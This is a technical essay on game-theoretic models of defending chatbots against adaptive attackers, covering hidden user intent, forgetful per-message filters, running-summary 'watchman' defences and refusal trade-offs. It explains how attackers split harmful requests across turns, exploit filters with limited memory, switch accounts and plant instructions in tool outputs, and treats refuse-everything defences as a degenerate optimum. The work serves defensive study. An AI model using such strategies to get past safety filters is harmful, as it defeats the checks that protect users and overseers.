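Here x gives the probabilities of the defender's actions, y gives the probabilities of the attacker's actions in each hidden state, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over the defender's action a and observation o, and b′ is the resulting belief. As in the lock example, b′ depends on y. Repeated updating still converges to V. The maximum is over probabilities rather than single actions, so an optimal defence may have to randomise.

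The belief determines the value of the game, but it doesn't always determine a safe reply. In the lock example, a detailed request raises the equilibrium belief to 25%, where answering and refusing have the same expected loss. A defender that considered only this belief could choose either, but it has to answer one time in three to guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.22. Horák and colleagues construct defences from separate guarantees for each hidden state. In the lock example, these limit the expected loss to 1 from a malicious user and about 0.13 from a benign one, whatever strategy the attacker uses. A defence can then be stationary if its state records the guarantees it still has to meet, rather than the belief alone.

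Their algorithm first bounds the game's value by solving two easier problems. Letting the defender see the state gives an upper bound. Fixing a defence that chooses uniformly at random gives a lower bound and leaves the attacker with an MDP to solve. The algorithm then narrows the gap between the bounds at the beliefs that matter most. In a game where two pursuers search for an evader on a grid three cells high, it took 4.5 seconds when the grid was three cells wide and nearly three hours when it was seven wide. At eight wide, with 3,171 states, it had not reached the required precision after ten hours. The number of states wasn't the only difficulty, since the algorithm solved a different search game with 4,656 states in under ten minutes. A chatbot whose states include transcripts is still far beyond this range.

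### What undecidability rules out

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, without discounting, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP with an unlimited number of steps whether some policy succeeds with more than a given probability. A POMDP is a special case of the two-player game in which the attacker has no choices, so no algorithm can answer the corresponding question for every such game either.

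A good policy can exist even though no general method can determine how good the best one is. Renault reports that Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite POMDP has a long-run value, and that Venel and Ziliotto proved in 2016 that deterministic strategies can get arbitrarily close to that value.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent a developer from solving a particular game, or any finite game with a turn limit. Discounting allows approximate solutions as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum possible value is 100, and ignoring everything after the first 459 turns changes the value by less than 1. Solving the remaining 459-turn game may still be impractical.

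### A defence that guesses the user's intent

In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) propose a defence that estimates the user's intent before every reply. They model the conversation as an MDP whose state is the full transcript and whose action is the reply. The user is part of the environment, represented by a probability distribution over the next message. They acknowledge that the problem is really partially observable, because the reward depends on the user's hidden intent.

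The defender gets a reward of 1 for helping a benign user, and another 1 whenever a separate guardrail model judges the reply safe. If a refusal counts as safe but unhelpful, the totals are as follows:

| Reply | Benign user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer judged safe | 2 | 1 |
| Helpful answer judged unsafe | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

If the guardrail model judges only the words, this reward removes the dilemma in the lock example. For a single reply to either kind of user, an answer judged safe is at least as good as a refusal, and an answer judged unsafe is never better than a refusal, so the defender doesn't need to know the user's intent. The dilemma returns if the same answer counts as safe for the homeowner and unsafe for the burglar.

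The defence first uses a language model to write several guesses about the user's intent. A trained scoring model, called a critic, estimates the long-run reward from acting on each guess, and the defence picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The language model then writes several replies based on that guess, and the defence chooses among them in the same way, using a second critic. Only the critics need training, so developers can add them to an existing model. During training, Belaire and colleagues always include one guess that the user is benign and one that the user is malicious, so that the critic is trained on both possibilities.

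To make the defence more cautious, they add another critic that measures how much better a guess does than the worst guess sampled at the same turn, totalled over future turns. The combined score is β times the ordinary critic's score minus (1 − β) times this difference. If both critics are exact, this equals

(2β − 1)Q + (1 − β)W

where Q is the expected total reward and W is the expected total when every turn counts only the worst sampled guess. With β = 3/4, for example, the score is Q/2 + W/4, which favours guesses that lead to conversations where even the worst guess does reasonably well. Below β = 1/2, however, the weight on Q is negative, so the defence would prefer a lower expected reward if W were the same. The worst case also covers only the guesses that the language model happened to write, and it may never think of the attacker's real plan.

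Belaire and colleagues prove that if the defence samples several guesses from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the average score is never lower than if it took the model's first guess. For example, if the model is equally likely to write a guess that scores 0 or one that scores 1, a defence that samples two guesses picks one that scores 1 about 62% of the time, instead of 50%. With more samples, this approaches 73%.

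The theorem is about improvement in the critic's score, so it does not prove that the defence is minimax-optimal. The critic learns from simulated users, and its scores are reliable only if real users respond in similar ways. An attacker who knows the defence can make a malicious request look benign, just as the burglar can switch from detailed requests to vague ones. The method resisted more simulated attacks than the same model without it, but the proof does not guarantee any minimum performance against an attacker who adapts to the critic.

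## Proofs for a defender with limited memory

The defence of Belaire and colleagues reads the full transcript before each reply, but many deployed defences have less to work from. A long conversation can exceed the model's context window, and some filters screen each message separately. A user can also open a new session or account that the defender may be unable to link to the old one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that designers may want an AI agent to forget sensitive data. It also notes that a team whose members can barely communicate behaves like a single forgetful player.

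In game theory, a player has *imperfect recall* if it forgets something it once knew, including its own past actions. This differs from hidden intent because the defender once had the missing information, and better record-keeping could preserve it.

### The two-turn game without a transcript

The earlier two-turn game shows how forgetting can hurt the defender. The defender gains 1 per answer but loses 10 if it answers both A and C. If it sees the transcript, it can guarantee 1. Suppose instead that it sees only the current request, so it knows neither what came before nor which turn it is.

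The defender then has four deterministic rules. Refusing everything earns 0. Answering only A earns 0 from an attacker who sends C twice, and answering only C earns 0 from one who sends A twice. Answering everything earns −8 from an attacker who sends both. The most a deterministic rule can guarantee is therefore 0.

Now let the defender answer A with probability a and C with probability c, tossing a new coin each turn. If the attacker fixes both messages in advance, the defender's expected score is

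- 2a if the attacker sends A twice
- 2c if it sends C twice
- a + c − 10ac if it sends one of each.

The game is symmetric in A and C, so we can assume that c is no larger than a. If c is below 1/10, the last score, c + a(1 − 10c), increases with a, so the defender should always answer A. Its guarantee is then the smaller of 2c and 1 − 9c. These are equal at c = 1/11, giving 2/11, or about 0.18. If c is 1/10 or more, the last score is at most 2c − 10c², which never exceeds 1/10. The best guarantee is therefore 2/11.

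That defence fails badly against an attacker who watches the replies. The attacker opens with C, which the defender answers one time in eleven. If the defender answers, the attacker sends A, which this defence always answers, and the defender ends with −8. If the defender refuses, the attacker sends C again, which earns the defender 1/11 on average. The defender's expected score is 1/11 × (−8) + 10/11 × 1/11, or about −0.64.

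To find the best defence against this attacker, suppose again that c is no larger than a. If the attacker opens with C, switches to A after an answer and repeats C after a refusal, the defender expects

c(1 − 9a) + (1 − c)c = 2c − 9ac − c².

Since a is at least c, this is at most 2c − 10c², which reaches its maximum of 1/10 at c = 1/10. Answering both requests with probability 1/10 achieves this guarantee whichever request comes first.

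| What the defender can use | Guarantee if the attacker watches the replies | Guarantee if the attacker fixes its messages in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Current request, no randomness | 0 | 0 |
| Current request, new coin toss each turn | 1/10 | 2/11 |
| Current request, one coin toss kept throughout | 1/2 | 1 |
| Current request and turn number | 1 | 1 |
| Transcript | 1 | 1 |

A defender that keeps its coin toss chooses at the start whether to answer only A or only C. It never answers both A and C, and it averages 1 against any two messages fixed in advance. An attacker who watches the replies can lower that average to 1/2 by repeating a request that the defender has refused. Knowing the turn number is more useful, because a defender that answers the first request and refuses the second always gets 1. This rule is still worse for honest users than the transcript-based rule, which earns 2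 when a user repeats a request.

A defender that tosses a new coin each turn is also worse off committing first. It can then guarantee only 0.1, whereas if the attacker committed first, the defender could always get at least 0.5 by choosing the better of "answer only A" and "answer only C". The game therefore has no value and no equilibrium in strategies of this kind, even though both sides may randomise. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that games with imperfect recall may lack a Nash equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the defender randomise once over complete plans, like the defender that keeps the result of its coin toss. Their game then always has a value, but a filter that tosses a new coin for each message may be unable to achieve it.

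A developer who studied only the defender's problem against known, deterministic attackers would miss all this. Against each such attacker, always answering the request it sends first and always refusing the other does as well as any rule that reads the transcript. Berker and colleagues prove a related, more general result: in one-player games, forgetting does not worsen the player's best achievable result if chance plays no part and the player never returns to a decision that looks the same as an earlier one in the same game. In the two-turn game, forgetting hurts the defender because it has to use one rule against every attacker.

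### Randomness as a substitute for memory

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give an example of imperfect recall without an opponent. A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a bad area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*.

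Without randomness, the driver must do the same thing at both exits, so his best choice is to stay on the highway and get 1. If he leaves with probability q at each exit, he expects 4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)², which peaks at 4/3 when q = 1/3. Randomness helps him because it lets him act differently at two places he can't tell apart, not because it surprises an opponent, since he has none.

Absentmindedness is the only reason to randomise in a one-player problem, a result Piccione and Rubinstein credit to John Isbell (1957). A filter that reads one message at a time is absentminded if the same request can arrive twice in a conversation. Isbell also suggested thinking of the forgetful player as an organisation whose many agents share a goal and follow fixed instructions. This description fits a company running thousands of copies of one filter.

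The driver can spoil a good plan by reconsidering it on the road. If he plans to leave with probability 1/3, he reaches the second exit two times in three, so when he comes to an exit, the probability that it is the first is 0.6. Given that belief, and assuming he will use the same probability at any later exit, his best choice is to leave with probability 2/3. A driver who always did this would get an average payoff of only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein called the conflict between the plan and the later choice a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. A developer who fixes the whole rule before release is planning, so the guarantees in the table don't depend on who is right.

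Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied memoryless policies in POMDPs. Their example has two states that look the same to the player. In each state, the right action earns a reward and moves the player to the other state, while the wrong action loses the same amount and leaves the player in place. The right action differs between the states. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who sees the state gets 10 in total. The best deterministic memoryless policy gets at most −8, because after one success it keeps choosing the wrong action. Choosing each action with equal probability averages 0, and alternating between the two gets at least 8. Increasing the reward and the matching penalty can make all these gaps arbitrarily wide.

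Alternating requires a clock, such as the turn number in the two-turn game. A clock can also help players who remember a little. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) reports that when a player sees only a window of recent observations, policies that vary periodically over time can outperform stationary ones.

However, random choice can be a very poor substitute for memory. In an example by Berker and colleagues, a player has to choose left five times and then right five times, and loses everything after any mistake. This is trivial for a player with memory. If the player's memory resets before every choice, the best policy is to flip a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024.

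A defence with limited memory is also harder to optimise. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), two-player zero-sum games can be solved in polynomial time when both players have perfect recall, but the problem is NP-hard if one player has imperfect recall. Even with a single player, finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-complete, as *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) made the search for randomised policies somewhat easier by proving that some optimal memoryless policy needs only limited randomness.

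### Why a fixed window can fail

La Malfa and colleagues prove that for some conversations, no memoryless defence can be both perfectly safe and useful. Their proof uses an *ambiguous fragment*, a message that appears at the same turn of two conversations, one benign and one malicious. In the benign conversation, the user benefits if the defender answers the fragment but not if it refuses. In the malicious one, answering makes the whole transcript harmful, while refusing keeps it harmless. The answer must also look harmless on its own.

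For example, one user might start by mentioning that they're locked out of their own flat, and another that they want to get into a neighbour's. Both later send the same message asking how to open a common type of lock. A defender that reads only that message can't tell the two users apart.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that if an ambiguous fragment exists, no memoryless defender can have zero probability of failure and still give this benign user any help on average. To prove this, let p be the probability that the defender answers the fragment. The attacker can send the malicious sequence of messages regardless of the replies, so harm occurs with probability at least p. Zero probability of failure therefore requires p = 0, which means the benign user gets no help.

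The same argument covers defenders that accept some risk. If a filter answers the fragment with probability p, the attacker succeeds with probability at least p. The benign user's expected benefit is at most p, because helpfulness is at most 1 in the paper's model. At p = 0.05, the attacker succeeds at least 5% of the time and the user gets at most 5% of the possible benefit. If every useful conversation depends on an ambiguous fragment, a memoryless defence that is perfectly safe can't help any user.

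The definition requires that answering the fragment make the malicious conversation harmful, *whatever the defender replied earlier*. The two-turn game doesn't satisfy this, because answering C is harmless if the defender refused A. A memoryless defender can avoid all harm in that game by answering A and always refusing C, though users who need C get no help. The theorem therefore applies when the earlier messages alone determine whether an answer would be harmful, and it doesn't cover every attack that collects harmful material from several replies.

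Letting the defender see more messages doesn't solve the problem. For any window shorter than the conversation, La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in the first message. By the last turn, that message has left the window, so the defender must treat both users alike, and the previous argument applies. This shows that every window length fails in some game, but not that a long window fails in most real conversations.

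La Malfa and colleagues also limit the window to the user's messages. They leave out the defender's replies on purpose, because a defender could use them to record what it had seen. For instance, it could begin every reply with a particular word once a dangerous message had appeared, and keep doing so as long as its previous reply was visible. The warning would then remain long after the message had left the window. A chatbot's context window normally includes its own replies, so the theorem doesn't rule out a safe and useful chatbot with a limited window. It does apply to a filter that reads only the user's last few messages.

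### Keeping a running summary

As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose a *watchman*, which keeps a running summary of the conversation. After each new message, a fixed rule updates the summary using the message and the defender's last reply. The defender then sees only the message and the updated summary. The defender has no memory if the summary never changes, and has the full transcript if the summary stores everything.

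In the paper, a history is unsafe to answer if, for some malicious goal and some later messages, answering now could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. Theorem 5.1 requires four conditions.

- Histories with the same summary are either all safe to answer or all unsafe.
- Whenever a benign user needs an answer to get any benefit, answering is safe.
- A conversation in which the defender refuses every message is never harmful.
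- If several benign users need help at the same message and summary, there is one answer that helps all of them.

The defender can then refuse when the summary marks the history as unsafe and give the helpful answer otherwise. By the theorem, this defence never fails and gives some expected help to every benign user who has a chance of reaching a point where an answer is needed.

The defender never fails. At the last message it answered, the summary marked the history as safe, and the defender refused everything afterwards, so the conversation can't be harmful by the definition of "safe to answer". If the defender answered nothing, the condition on refusals covers the case. The proof holds however the attacker adapts.

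In the two-turn game, the summary can be a list of the requests the defender has answered. If harm means answering both A and C, the theorem's defence refuses only a request that would complete the pair. Backward induction gave the same optimal rule earlier, for a defender that could see the transcript.

The condition on benign users is the most demanding one. Suppose an honest user benefits only if the defender answers both A and C. Once the defender has answered A, answering C is unsafe, because an attacker could have sent the same messages. The condition then fails, as it would for a homeowner and a burglar who write exactly the same things. A watchman that restores facts the defender has forgotten can't reveal the user's intent, because it never appeared in the transcript.

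New accounts cause a similar problem. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a group of coordinated attackers is equivalent to a single attacker who sends all their messages, but their model assumes that one defender receives every message. If the attackers use accounts that the defender can't connect, the defender starts with an empty summary for each account.

### How large the summary must be

La Malfa and colleagues consider a game with m fragments in which answering any message becomes harmful once all m have appeared. If the conversation can last at least 2m turns, an exact watchman needs at least 2ᵐ possible summaries.

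The proof compares two conversations with different sets of fragments, where the first contains a fragment that the second lacks. Suppose the defender's summary is the same for both. In both conversations, the attacker now sends every fragment missing from the first, and the defender refuses each time. The first conversation then contains all m fragments and is unsafe to answer, while the second still lacks one and is safe. The summaries started out equal and received the same updates, so they are still equal, and the defender gets one of the two cases wrong. Each of the 2ᵐ possible sets of fragments therefore needs its own summary.

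The defender only needs to record which of the m fragments have appeared, which takes m bits. With 20 fragments, there are 1,048,576 possible summaries, but each fits in three bytes. This small record is enough only if the developer knows which fragments to track. Ordinary text compression doesn't solve that problem, because a summary that preserves the general meaning of a conversation may still drop the detail that makes the next answer dangerous.

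Recognising a harmful combination can be harder than storing its parts. Suppose the watchman has kept N items and can only ask a judge whether a given subset of them, together with the new message, is harmful. If the judge's verdicts follow no pattern, a deterministic watchman may have to ask about all 2ᴺ subsets, because the one it skipped could be the only harmful one. Even if it randomises its questions and may be wrong up to a third of the time, the watchman still needs at least 2ᴺ/3 questions on average in the worst case, or about 350,000 for 20 items.

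The bound disappears if harm is *monotone*, meaning that adding material to a harmful combination never makes it harmless. The watchman can then ask one question about everything it has kept, because if any subset is harmful, so is the full set. Monotonicity seems a reasonable assumption about what an attacker has learned, since extra replies don't take earlier ones away. But the single question works only if the judge's verdicts are monotone too, and they may not be if a large amount of irrelevant text makes a real judge overlook a harmful combination.

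### When the watchman makes mistakes

La Malfa and colleagues also bound the probability of harm when the watchman is imperfect. Let δ be the largest probability, over all unsafe histories, that the watchman marks a history as safe. If it uses independent randomness for each judgement, the probability of harm over N turns is at most Nδ. With a miss rate δ of 1%, this bound is 20% over 20 turns. Keeping the bound to 1% over 100 turns requires a miss rate of at most 0.01%.

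False alarms do not accumulate as misses do. If the watchman has at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each history where a benign user needs help, the defender keeps at least 95% of the helpfulness it would have with an exact watchman, however long the conversation. This result assumes that the benefits of separate answers add up and that benign users' messages don't depend on the replies. In long conversations, it may therefore be worth accepting more false alarms to reduce misses.

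The miss rate in this bound is a worst case, not the average error that developers usually measure. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same history has a miss rate of 100% if it misses even one unsafe history, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case. In an extreme case, a filter that marks everything as safe is 99.9% accurate on a test set where one conversation in a thousand is unsafe, but an attacker who sends that conversation succeeds every time.

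Learning a rule that is accurate on average can be easy. Suppose there are 100 known fragments, and answering becomes unsafe once all the fragments in some unknown subset have appeared. A program can estimate this subset by keeping only the fragments that occur in every unsafe training example. About 7,200 labelled conversations are enough for an error rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But the estimate always contains every fragment needed for harm and can contain others too, so all the program's mistakes are missed attacks, which are the ones an attacker will look for.

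To catch the harmful combination reliably, the program may have to wrongly refuse most of the others. Suppose that the combination has five fragments, and that each training conversation shows at most 10 of the 100. By La Malfa and colleagues' bound, a program that must flag the harmful combination with 99% probability after 10,000 such conversations will wrongly refuse at least 92% of the possible five-fragment combinations, averaged over which one is harmful. The program can avoid this if the judge lets it test conversations that contain 99 of the fragments. It then needs only 100 tests, each leaving out a different fragment, because a fragment belongs to the harmful combination exactly when leaving it out makes the conversation safe.

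### What "stationary" means when the summary is the state

A defence based on a watchman's summary can change its reply to the same request during a conversation, but it is stationary if the summary counts as part of the state. A lemma in *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* shows that a strategy with a given finite memory is optimal in the original game exactly when the matching stationary strategy is optimal in an enlarged game, whose states each pair an original state with a memory state. The memory always starts in the same state and updates deterministically, so each history in one game corresponds to exactly one history in the other.

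The lemma assumes perfect information, so the player sees the original state as well as its memory. A defender that discards the transcript has only the current message and its summary. For the one-to-two theorem to apply, these must determine the reward for each reply and the possible continuations. The list of answered requests meets this condition in the endless, discounted version of the two-turn game. If the summary merges situations that need different replies, the defender faces the same problem as the absentminded driver, and its best rule may need to randomise or keep track of the turn number.

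La Malfa and colleagues set a weaker requirement for the summary, which only has to show whether answering now is safe. Under their other conditions, such a summary is enough for a deterministic defence that never fails, but it may not be enough for the most helpful one. Their update rule and safety labels may also change from turn to turn. If they do, the defence is stationary only if the state includes the turn number, and the number of states then stays finite only if the conversation has a maximum length.

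## Payoffs that have two aims or change

A watchman can guarantee that a defence never fails, but a defender that refuses everything can guarantee the same without any memory. Most of the proofs so far assume that the payoff is a single fixed score and that the attacker's aim is the exact opposite of the defender's, and neither assumption fits a real chatbot well.

### When safety is the only score

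Refusing everything is an optimal defence in the safety game of La Malfa and colleagues if refusals alone never cause harm. They prove this in Proposition 6.1 by showing that this defence gets 0, the best possible score, against every attacker. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it does, so every attack strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with this defence. A developer whose training reached an equilibrium of this game would not know from that alone whether the defence was careful or useless.

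Their alternative makes safety a requirement and uses helpfulness to choose among the defences that meet it. Let D₀ be the set of defences with zero probability of harm against every attacker. The developer then looks for the defence with the most worst-case help:

max over D in D₀ of { min over benign users u of E[help that D gives u] }

The watchman defence belongs to D₀, and La Malfa and colleagues prove that it solves this problem under two further assumptions. First, help adds up across turns and benign users' messages don't depend on the replies, so the defender never gains by giving less help now to give more later. Second, at every point in a benign conversation that the summary marks as unsafe, some attacker can produce the same message and summary and make any answer harmful. No defence in D₀ can then answer at those points, and the watchman defence gives the most helpful answer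 everywhere else.

When a defence is scored by its worst case over benign users, refusing everything can be optimal again. This happens if even one honest user can't get help without some risk, because the minimum is then 0 for every defence in D₀. A homeowner who writes exactly what a burglar would write is such a user. The theorem's conditions exclude this homeowner, but a developer can't rule out such users. Averaging over benign users instead would break the tie between the defences in D₀, though the developer would have to know how common each kind of user is.

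*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* instead adds wrongful refusals to the zero-sum score during training. The defender loses points for refusing a harmless prompt, and the attacker gains the same number. The attacker therefore also rewrites harmless prompts to look dangerous. Refusing everything no longer wins, but the developer has to choose in advance how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful reply.

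### A limit on harm

A developer who finds that choice difficult can set a limit instead, and maximise help while keeping the probability of harm below it. If the users' behaviour is fixed, this is a constrained MDP, the subject of a book by Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The decision maker has several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to keep above set levels:

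maximise V₀(D) subject to Vᵢ(D) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

Here Vᵢ(D) is the expected total of reward i under policy D, and θᵢ is the lowest total the developer will accept. To limit harm, the developer can use a reward of −1 for each harmful reply.

Suppose a chatbot receives one borderline request. Answering is worth 1 to the user but does harm 10% of the time, and the developer accepts at most a 4% chance of harm. The only deterministic rules are to answer, which breaks the limit, and to refuse, which is worth nothing to the user. Answering with probability 40% meets the limit and gives the user an average value of 0.4. Memory can't replace randomness here, as it can in the try-once game, because there is only one request.

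The one-to-two theorem therefore does not apply here. The developer can express the limit as a ranking of the kind the theorem allows, by placing every distribution that breaks the limit below every one that respects it and otherwise ordering distributions by average help. But the theorem requires the one-player game, which has no attacker, to have an optimal deterministic stationary strategy, and this game has none.

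An optimal *randomised* stationary policy still exists under standard conditions, even with infinitely many states, according to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018). *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. For example, suppose the chatbot receives ten of these borderline requests and the developer allows 0.45 harmful replies on average. The defender can answer the first four, toss a fair coin to decide whether to answer the fifth, and refuse the rest. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has a similar result for long-run averages, where K constraints require randomising in at most K states.

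A penalty for harmful replies can't always replace the limit. Suppose the defender maximises help minus a penalty λ for each harmful reply. In the one-request example, an answer is then worth 1 − 0.1λ, so the best rule always answers if λ is below 10 and always refuses if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, every rule scores 0, so the defender has no reason to prefer answering 40% of the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the general case. An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimum, so a weighted reward isn't enough when every deterministic policy is worse than the constrained optimum.

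The same post notes that randomised decisions are hard to justify to customers, who may ask why the system treated them differently. Avoiding randomness lowers performance and also makes the computation harder. When all the rewards share one discount factor, a linear program can determine whether some policy meets the limits, but the question is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic.

The best policy can also depend on where the process starts, which never happens in an ordinary discounted MDP. If only 40% of conversations contain the borderline request, the defender can answer it every time and do harm in only 4% of all conversations, which meets a 4% limit. Attackers can raise the 40% by sending more such requests, so a limit measured over ordinary traffic may not hold during an attack. A limit that must hold in every conversation has to allow for the worst request an attacker can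 send. If the defender can't tell the borderline request from one that is certain to do harm, it can answer only 4% of the time.

A limit on wrongful refusals works the same way in reverse. Suppose that honest and malicious users send identical messages and the developer allows the chatbot to refuse at most 30% of honest users. The safest defence then refuses 30% of these messages at random, and 70% of the attacks succeed.

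Less is known about constraints in games with two active players. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (Altman, Sarkar and Solan) reduces a zero-sum game with side constraints to a linear program, but only when a single player influences how the state changes. In a conversation, both the messages and the replies change the transcript, so the result doesn't apply.

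### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that uses tools to complete tasks for a user, while an attacker hides instructions in the text the tools return. In training, the two sides receive these rewards.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, agent completes the task | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
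| Attack fails, agent doesn't complete the task | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The 0.05 is a bonus for correctly formatted attacks, so a failed attack with incorrect formatting earns 0. The attacker's reward doesn't depend on whether the user's task gets done, but the defender's does, so the sum of their rewards varies. Game theorists call such a game *general-sum*.

If S is the share of tasks that the agent completes safely and H is the share in which the attack succeeds, the defender's average reward is 1.2S − 0.8H − 0.2. An agent that does nothing scores −0.2, and so does one that completes 40% of its tasks safely and falls for attacks in the other 60%. Safe completions can therefore offset successful attacks across many tasks, even though finishing the work can't make up for a successful attack within a single task. A developer who finds this trade-off unacceptable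 needs a larger penalty for successful attacks or a separate limit on H.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety training is inherently non-zero-sum. Their attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request while keeping its meaning. The defender should answer benign requests and "deflect" harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good deflection. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, and that the resulting defender won't be robust. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers harmful requests or deflects benign ones, so neither player benefits from gibberish.

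They also claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Each player's payoff includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the defender has a unique best reply to each prompt if it knows whether the request is harmful or benign. The proof treats this reply as independent of the attacker's strategy, and its formula for the optimal defender includes this hidden label. The argument works if the prompt reveals the label. If a homeowner and a burglar can send the same prompt, the best reply depends on how often each does so, which the attacker influences. With finitely many prompts and replies, some equilibrium still exists, but the proof doesn't establish that there is only one.

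In a zero-sum game with a value, the minimax defence, the defence at a Nash equilibrium and the best rule to commit to in advance all guarantee the same result. The three can differ when attacks cost money. Suppose honest users and attackers word a request identically. If the defender refuses it, the defender loses 1 because honest users go without help. An attack costs the attacker 1 to mount. If the defender answers, the attack brings in 4 and the defender loses 5. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

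| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Defender answers | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Defender refuses | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The minimax defence always refuses, because any chance of answering would give the defender an expected payoff below −1 against an attacker who always attacks. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender refuses 75% of the time and the attacker attacks 20% of the time. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, the same as not attacking. Answering gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−5) = −1, the same as refusing.

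A developer that commits first can do better. If it announces a refusal rate of 76%, an attacker would lose 0.04 on average by attacking, so a profit-seeking attacker does not attack and the developer loses only 0.76.

| Defence | Share of requests refused | Payoff against a profit-seeking attacker | Payoff if someone always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 100% | −1 | −1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 75% | −1 (if the attacker also plays the equilibrium) | −2 |
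| Commitment | 76% | −0.76 | −1.96 |

Strictly speaking, the best commitment may not exist. The defender can always gain a little by lowering its refusal rate slightly, as long as the rate stays above 75%. At exactly 75%, the attacker is indifferent, and the defender gets −0.75 only if the attacker stays away.

Commitment can matter even when the defender sees everything. Suppose the defender can recognise a minor attack and either ignore it and lose 1 or investigate it and lose 2. An investigation makes the attacker lose more than it gains from the attack. Once an attack has happened, the defender loses less by ignoring it, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the attacker attacks and the defender ignores it. A defender committed to investigating every attack deters a profit-seeking attacker and loses nothing. But it loses 2 whenever somebody attacks anyway, whereas ignoring the attack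 never loses more than 1, so the minimax defence is to ignore it.

A minimax defence can still exist in a general-sum game, because its definition uses only the defender's payoff. Replacing the attacker's real payoff with the negative of the defender's makes the game zero-sum, so the earlier existence results apply under their usual conditions. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, but the defence may be too cautious. In the first example, the minimax defence turns away every honest user, even though a 76% refusal rate would make attacks unprofitable.

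If the score includes helpfulness, the imagined attacker also benefits from every wrongful refusal. A vandal or a competitor might want a chatbot to turn away customers, but most attackers gain nothing from refusals to other people. A developer with good evidence about attackers' motives can therefore use a less cautious defence. That advantage shrinks as attackers lose less by attacking. If attacking in the first example reduced the attacker's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, deterring it would take a refusal rate above 97.5%, which is almost the minimax defence.

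### Unknown scores and changing scores

Developers revise their policies and replace the models they use as judges. An unknown but fixed score is much easier to handle than one that changes without a known rule.

Suppose a developer has decided whether its chatbot may give exact drug doses, but the chatbot has no access to the decision. Giving a dose scores 1 if the policy allows it and −3 if it doesn't, while general advice always scores 0. The chatbot receives its score after each of 20 conversations. If both policies are equally likely, it should give a dose in the first conversation, then keep giving doses if that scored 1 and switch to general advice if it scored −3. This plan scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−3) = 8.5 on average. Adding the policy to the state makes the problem a POMDP, like the earlier problems with hidden intent.

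The same method works for a policy that changes by a known rule, such as on a set date or with a 5% probability after each conversation. If the chatbot can also see which policy is in force, the game still has perfect information.

If the policy can change arbitrarily after any conversation, the developer learns nothing about the next score from the first. The developer can then treat the policy as if an adversary chose it each time, which makes the game zero-sum again. In this example, the minimax defence is to give only general advice, which scores 0.

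If a new judge changes each transcript's score by at most ε, every defence's guarantee changes by at most ε, so the old minimax defence is within 2ε of the new optimum. But if the new judge reclassifies even one transcript from safe to harmful, that transcript's score in La Malfa and colleagues' game changes by a full point, and an attacker can aim for it.

The judge used in training also affects which defence a developer gets. Paulus and colleagues compared a judge that chooses the better of two replies with one that scores each reply separately. Training with separate scores appeared to produce higher rewards, but the two judges' rewards weren't comparable. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time against the defender trained on separate scores and 4.7% of the time against the one trained on comparisons.

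### Learning while the attacker adapts

A developer who can't predict the changes might let the defence learn as it goes. Researchers usually measure such learning by *regret*, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed action in hindsight. This comparison makes sense when the adversary ignores the learner's past actions, but *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that it has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts. Ordinary regret is calculated as if the attacker would have made the same moves against the fixed action.

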